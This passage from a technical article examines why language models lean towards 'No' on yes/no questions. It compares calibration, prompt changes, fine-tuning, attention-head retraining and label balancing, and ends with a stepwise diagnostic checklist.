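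| Arithmetic, yes/no | Tuned | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 | 0.159 | 0.008 |
| bAbI, yes/no | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 | 0.410 | 0.009 |
| bAbI, yes/no | Tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| EWoK, yes/no | Tuned | 75.0% | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 | 0.122 | 0.018 |
| SNLI, entailment | Tuned | 53.4% | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 | 0.305 | 0.101 |
| Humanities, four options | Base | 52.5% | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.125 | 0.064 |

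Contextual calibration lowered the tuned model's bias on all four yes/no datasets, so it did better here than in Reif and Schwartz's tests. Part of the reason may be that most questions in these datasets do not ask the model to compare two texts.

On bAbI, the tuned model was almost 28 points more accurate than the base model before correction, but the two were within a point of each other after RBCorr. So most of the apparent benefit of tuning on this dataset was a better cut-off between "Yes" and "No", and the base model could already tell most of the items apart. For the tuned model, the correction evened out the recalls, from about 100% and 74% to about 90% and 88%, but accuracy barely changed.

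### One correction rarely fits another setting

If a model had the same bias towards "No" whenever it was an option, a correction estimated on one yes/no dataset should work on another. Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether corrections transfer between datasets with the same number of options, between models in the same family, and between three prompt formats. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction achieved by a correction estimated in the target setting.

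| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful | Average change in accuracy, all pairs | Average change in bias, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points | 0.025 lower |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points | 0.030 higher |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% | about 0 | 0.014 higher |

This is evidence against a leaning that is the same size on every task. But the criterion is strict, and corrections from another dataset still helped a little on average, so part of the leaning may be shared across tasks. The experiment cannot show how much of the shared part came from instruction tuning, because half of the models were base models. A correction can also reflect quirks of the calibration questions, such as unusually easy "No" items in one dataset.

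A user who changes the prompt should estimate the correction again. Estimating it is also difficult for closed models, whose probabilities are often unavailable. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest sampling many answers to estimate the bias, but expect this to be less precise.

### What a shift cannot repair

All of these corrections move a cut-off without changing the order in which the model ranks the items. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* explains that the model's probabilities do not have to be accurate, as long as most of the positive items rank above most of the negative ones. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) criticises label-prior correction because it can shift a decision boundary but never reverse it. When Li and colleagues swapped the label names on an entailment dataset, ChatGPT and GPT-4 got nearly every item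 wrong. No shift towards one label would have fixed that, because the models were ranking the items backwards.

Labels of different lengths cause another problem. A model splits text into pieces called tokens, and a label such as "not duplicates" has more tokens than "duplicates". In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that models treat short and long labels inconsistently even after the usual adjustment for length. Their method, which calibrates the score of the whole label, improved F1 by up to 10% over earlier approaches.

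Correcting a model's scores is also easier than correcting the text it writes. Diffusion language models fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a batch-style correction applied during those passes repaired only 4 of 96 conditions.

### Changing the question

Users who cannot see a model's probabilities can still change the prompt, and Song and colleagues compared several ways of doing so. The table shows their results for questions where the model had no answer of its own. As before, each figure is accuracy when "No" is correct minus accuracy when "Yes" is correct, averaged over seven datasets.

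| Model | Plain yes/no | Choice of two statements | Yes/no with relevant context | Yes/no or "Unanswerable" | Yes/no with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | −0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

Replacing "Yes" and "No" with two full statements greatly reduced the lean towards "No" in three of the four models. Weighted F1, which averages the classes' F1 scores in proportion to how common each class is, rose in all four, for example from 0.43 to 0.57 for Qwen. But Llama and GPT-4o now leaned slightly towards the affirmative statement.

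Supplying the relevant text helped more, raising Llama's weighted F1 on these questions from 0.51 to 0.85 and GPT-4o's from 0.58 to 0.84. This is expected, since the model can then look up the answer. But Qwen still leaned heavily towards "No" when given the text.

The near-zero figures for "Unanswerable" look better than they are. The published rates suggest that Song and colleagues counted an abstention as a wrong answer, so a model that abstains on nearly everything scores close to zero. Qwen did roughly that. Abstaining is reasonable when a model doesn't know the answer, but abstentions also replaced 60% of Qwen's correct "No" answers, 25% of Llama's, 10% of Mistral's and 7% of GPT-4o's.

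Song and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning amplifies negative bias. Their negative bias score rose in most cases, but not always because the models answered "No" more often. On the questions in the table, Mistral and GPT-4o leaned further towards "No" when they reasoned, while Llama and Qwen leaned slightly less towards it. Qwen's score still rose, from 0.28 to 0.41, because reasoning removed its lean towards the negative statement in the other format.

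Reasoning is an unreliable remedy for these four models, and it makes some of them more biased. Unlike many 2026 models, none of the four was trained mainly for long reasoning. In Huang's tests on moral dilemmas, more reasoning roughly halved GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirmative verdicts.

### Retraining on a few examples

Reif and Schwartz also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA on 16 labelled examples of each target task, for five passes. This improved performance much more than contextual or domain-context calibration did. It lowered RSD in every setting but raised BiasScore, as instruction tuning often did. With eight or sixteen worked examples in the prompt, leave-one-out calibration nearly matched LoRA's performance, did better on both bias measures and needed far less computation.

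### Retraining the heads that favour "No"

Yu and colleagues targeted the attention heads that give more weight to "No" than to "Yes" in the instruction. They took HotpotQA questions that the model could answer in open-ended form, added the correct answer to each, and asked the model whether that answer was right, so the correct output was always "Yes". They then retrained the 30 heads with the highest negative attention scores, one at a time, using only the items where the model had wrongly said "No".

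Training only on "Yes" could easily create the opposite bias, so the method includes safeguards. It undoes the change to a head if that head's score or the whole model's score has gone up. It also stops altogether if the model's score falls below the lowest score among items the model had correctly answered "Yes".

The table shows results on two sets of answer-verification questions, before and after retraining. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong proposals.

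| Questions | Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (several facts) | Llama 3 8B | 0.859 → 0.815 | 0.555 → 0.683 | 72.0% → 75.7% | 9% → 16% |
| MuSiQue (several facts) | Mistral 7B | 0.848 → 0.802 | 0.416 → 0.594 | 64.9% → 70.7% | 7% → 15% |
| GSM8K (maths) | Llama 3 8B | 0.587 → 0.531 | 0.336 → 0.838 | 53.7% → 54.5% | 24% → 74% |
| GSM8K (maths) | Mistral 7B | 0.518 → 0.509 | 0.163 → 0.782 | 50.1% → 51.2% | 15% → 75% |

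The method worked on MuSiQue, where both models accepted many more correct answers and only a few more wrong ones. On maths, it replaced one default answer with another. The share of proposals to which Llama answered "Yes" rose from about 29% to about 79%, with almost no change in accuracy. Yu and colleagues treat the smaller gap between precision and recall and the higher F1 as a sign that the bias has shrunk. But a model can raise its F1 for "Yes" just by answering "Yes" more often. The retrained Llama scored 0.65, and a model that always answered "Yes" would score 0.67 on a balanced test.

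This failure is evidence about whether label bias carries over between tasks. Yu and colleagues in effect trained each model to verify proposed answers to general-knowledge questions, where the label was always "Yes", and the models then said "Yes" far more often to maths problems. They also shifted towards "Yes" on StrategyQA, a set of ordinary yes/no questions with no proposed answer, where Llama's recall rose from 0.795 to 0.875 and its precision fell from 0.919 to 0.864. The bias therefore carried over from one subject to another, and from answer verification to yes/no question answering. The evidence is limited because training used only "Yes" labels, the researchers ran no comparison with balanced labels, and they had chosen heads that respond to the words "Yes" and "No". Answers to open questions hardly changed, so the damage was mostly limited to choosing between "Yes" and "No".

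### Balancing the training data

The most direct way to prevent carry-over is to balance the labels in each source task. The five-option questions from the start of this article give 1,000 items with the answer "Yes" and 4,000 with "No". A developer could keep one wrong option per question, which leaves 2,000 items, or keep all 5,000 and give each "Yes" item four times the weight in training.

Another method, *logit adjustment*, leaves the data unchanged. During training, it adds the logarithm of each label's share to the model's score for that label, and these terms are removed afterwards. With 80% "No" labels, the added terms supply log-odds of −1.39 for "Yes", so training puts less pressure on the model to learn that shift itself. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) notes that one form of this adjustment is consistent with minimising *balanced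 error*, the average of the error rates for each class. That is the right goal if a missed "Yes" matters as much as a missed "No", however common each label is.

Training on equal numbers of examples per label should help when the target tasks have balanced labels or when nobody knows their balance, as is usual for a general-purpose model. It also helps with rare labels. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), language models fine-tuned to label texts tended to do worse on under-represented labels when trained on real-world label shares.

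It makes sense to balance the labels within each task, not just across the whole collection. Otherwise, a model could learn to favor one label under one instruction and the opposite label under another, and a new task that resembles only one of those tasks would inherit its bias.

Balancing lowers accuracy if the target has the same skew as the source, because it removes the 12 points that full carry-over added in the worked example. A user who knows the target's label balance can avoid this loss by adding the same −1.39 back as a correction to the output. A prior added this way is easier to see and change than one learned in training.

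Balancing can also expose other biases. When Krishna and colleagues balanced the Flipkart reviews, accuracy on film reviews fell, perhaps because the skew had been hiding a different error. Equal numbers are also not enough if the added "No" items are so easy that a model can reject them without checking. Some of the negative questions about images were this easy.

### Diagnosing a default answer

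These steps put the cheap checks first and should narrow down which remedy is worth trying.

1. **Measure recall for each answer.** Use labelled items from the real task, with equal numbers of each answer and plenty of hard cases. With 200 items per answer and recall around 70%, a gap of less than about 9 points could be chance.
2. **Vary the prompt.** Remove any worked examples, reverse the order of the options, and reword the question so that the correct answer flips. Then replace "Yes" and "No" with two statements of similar length. If the gap disappears after one of these changes, keep the change.
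3. **Ask the same questions openly.** If the model gives wrong answers of its own, its "No" may be an honest mistake, and it needs better information or more skill. If it doesn't know, supply context or let it abstain, and check how many good answers the abstentions replace.
4. **Estimate a correction on half of the items and test it on the other half.** If the gap closes and accuracy rises, the bias was hiding skill. If the gap closes but accuracy stays flat, the model still can't tell the items apart well enough, and calibration will only change which mistakes it makes. Bhatt and Ivanova recommend RBCorr for this kind of check, and *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, uses contextual and batch calibration to test whether label bias explains its models' lopsided answers.
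5. **Retrain only if a correction is impractical or not enough.** Include both answers in the training items, and measure both recalls again on a different yes/no task, in case the retraining has created a new default answer there.
6. **Look for a source task last.** This needs access to the training data. Count the labels in the tasks that share the target's answer words, then train two copies of the model with the balance of the most suspicious task reversed in one of them. If the gap on the target moves with the labels, balance that task before the next round of training.
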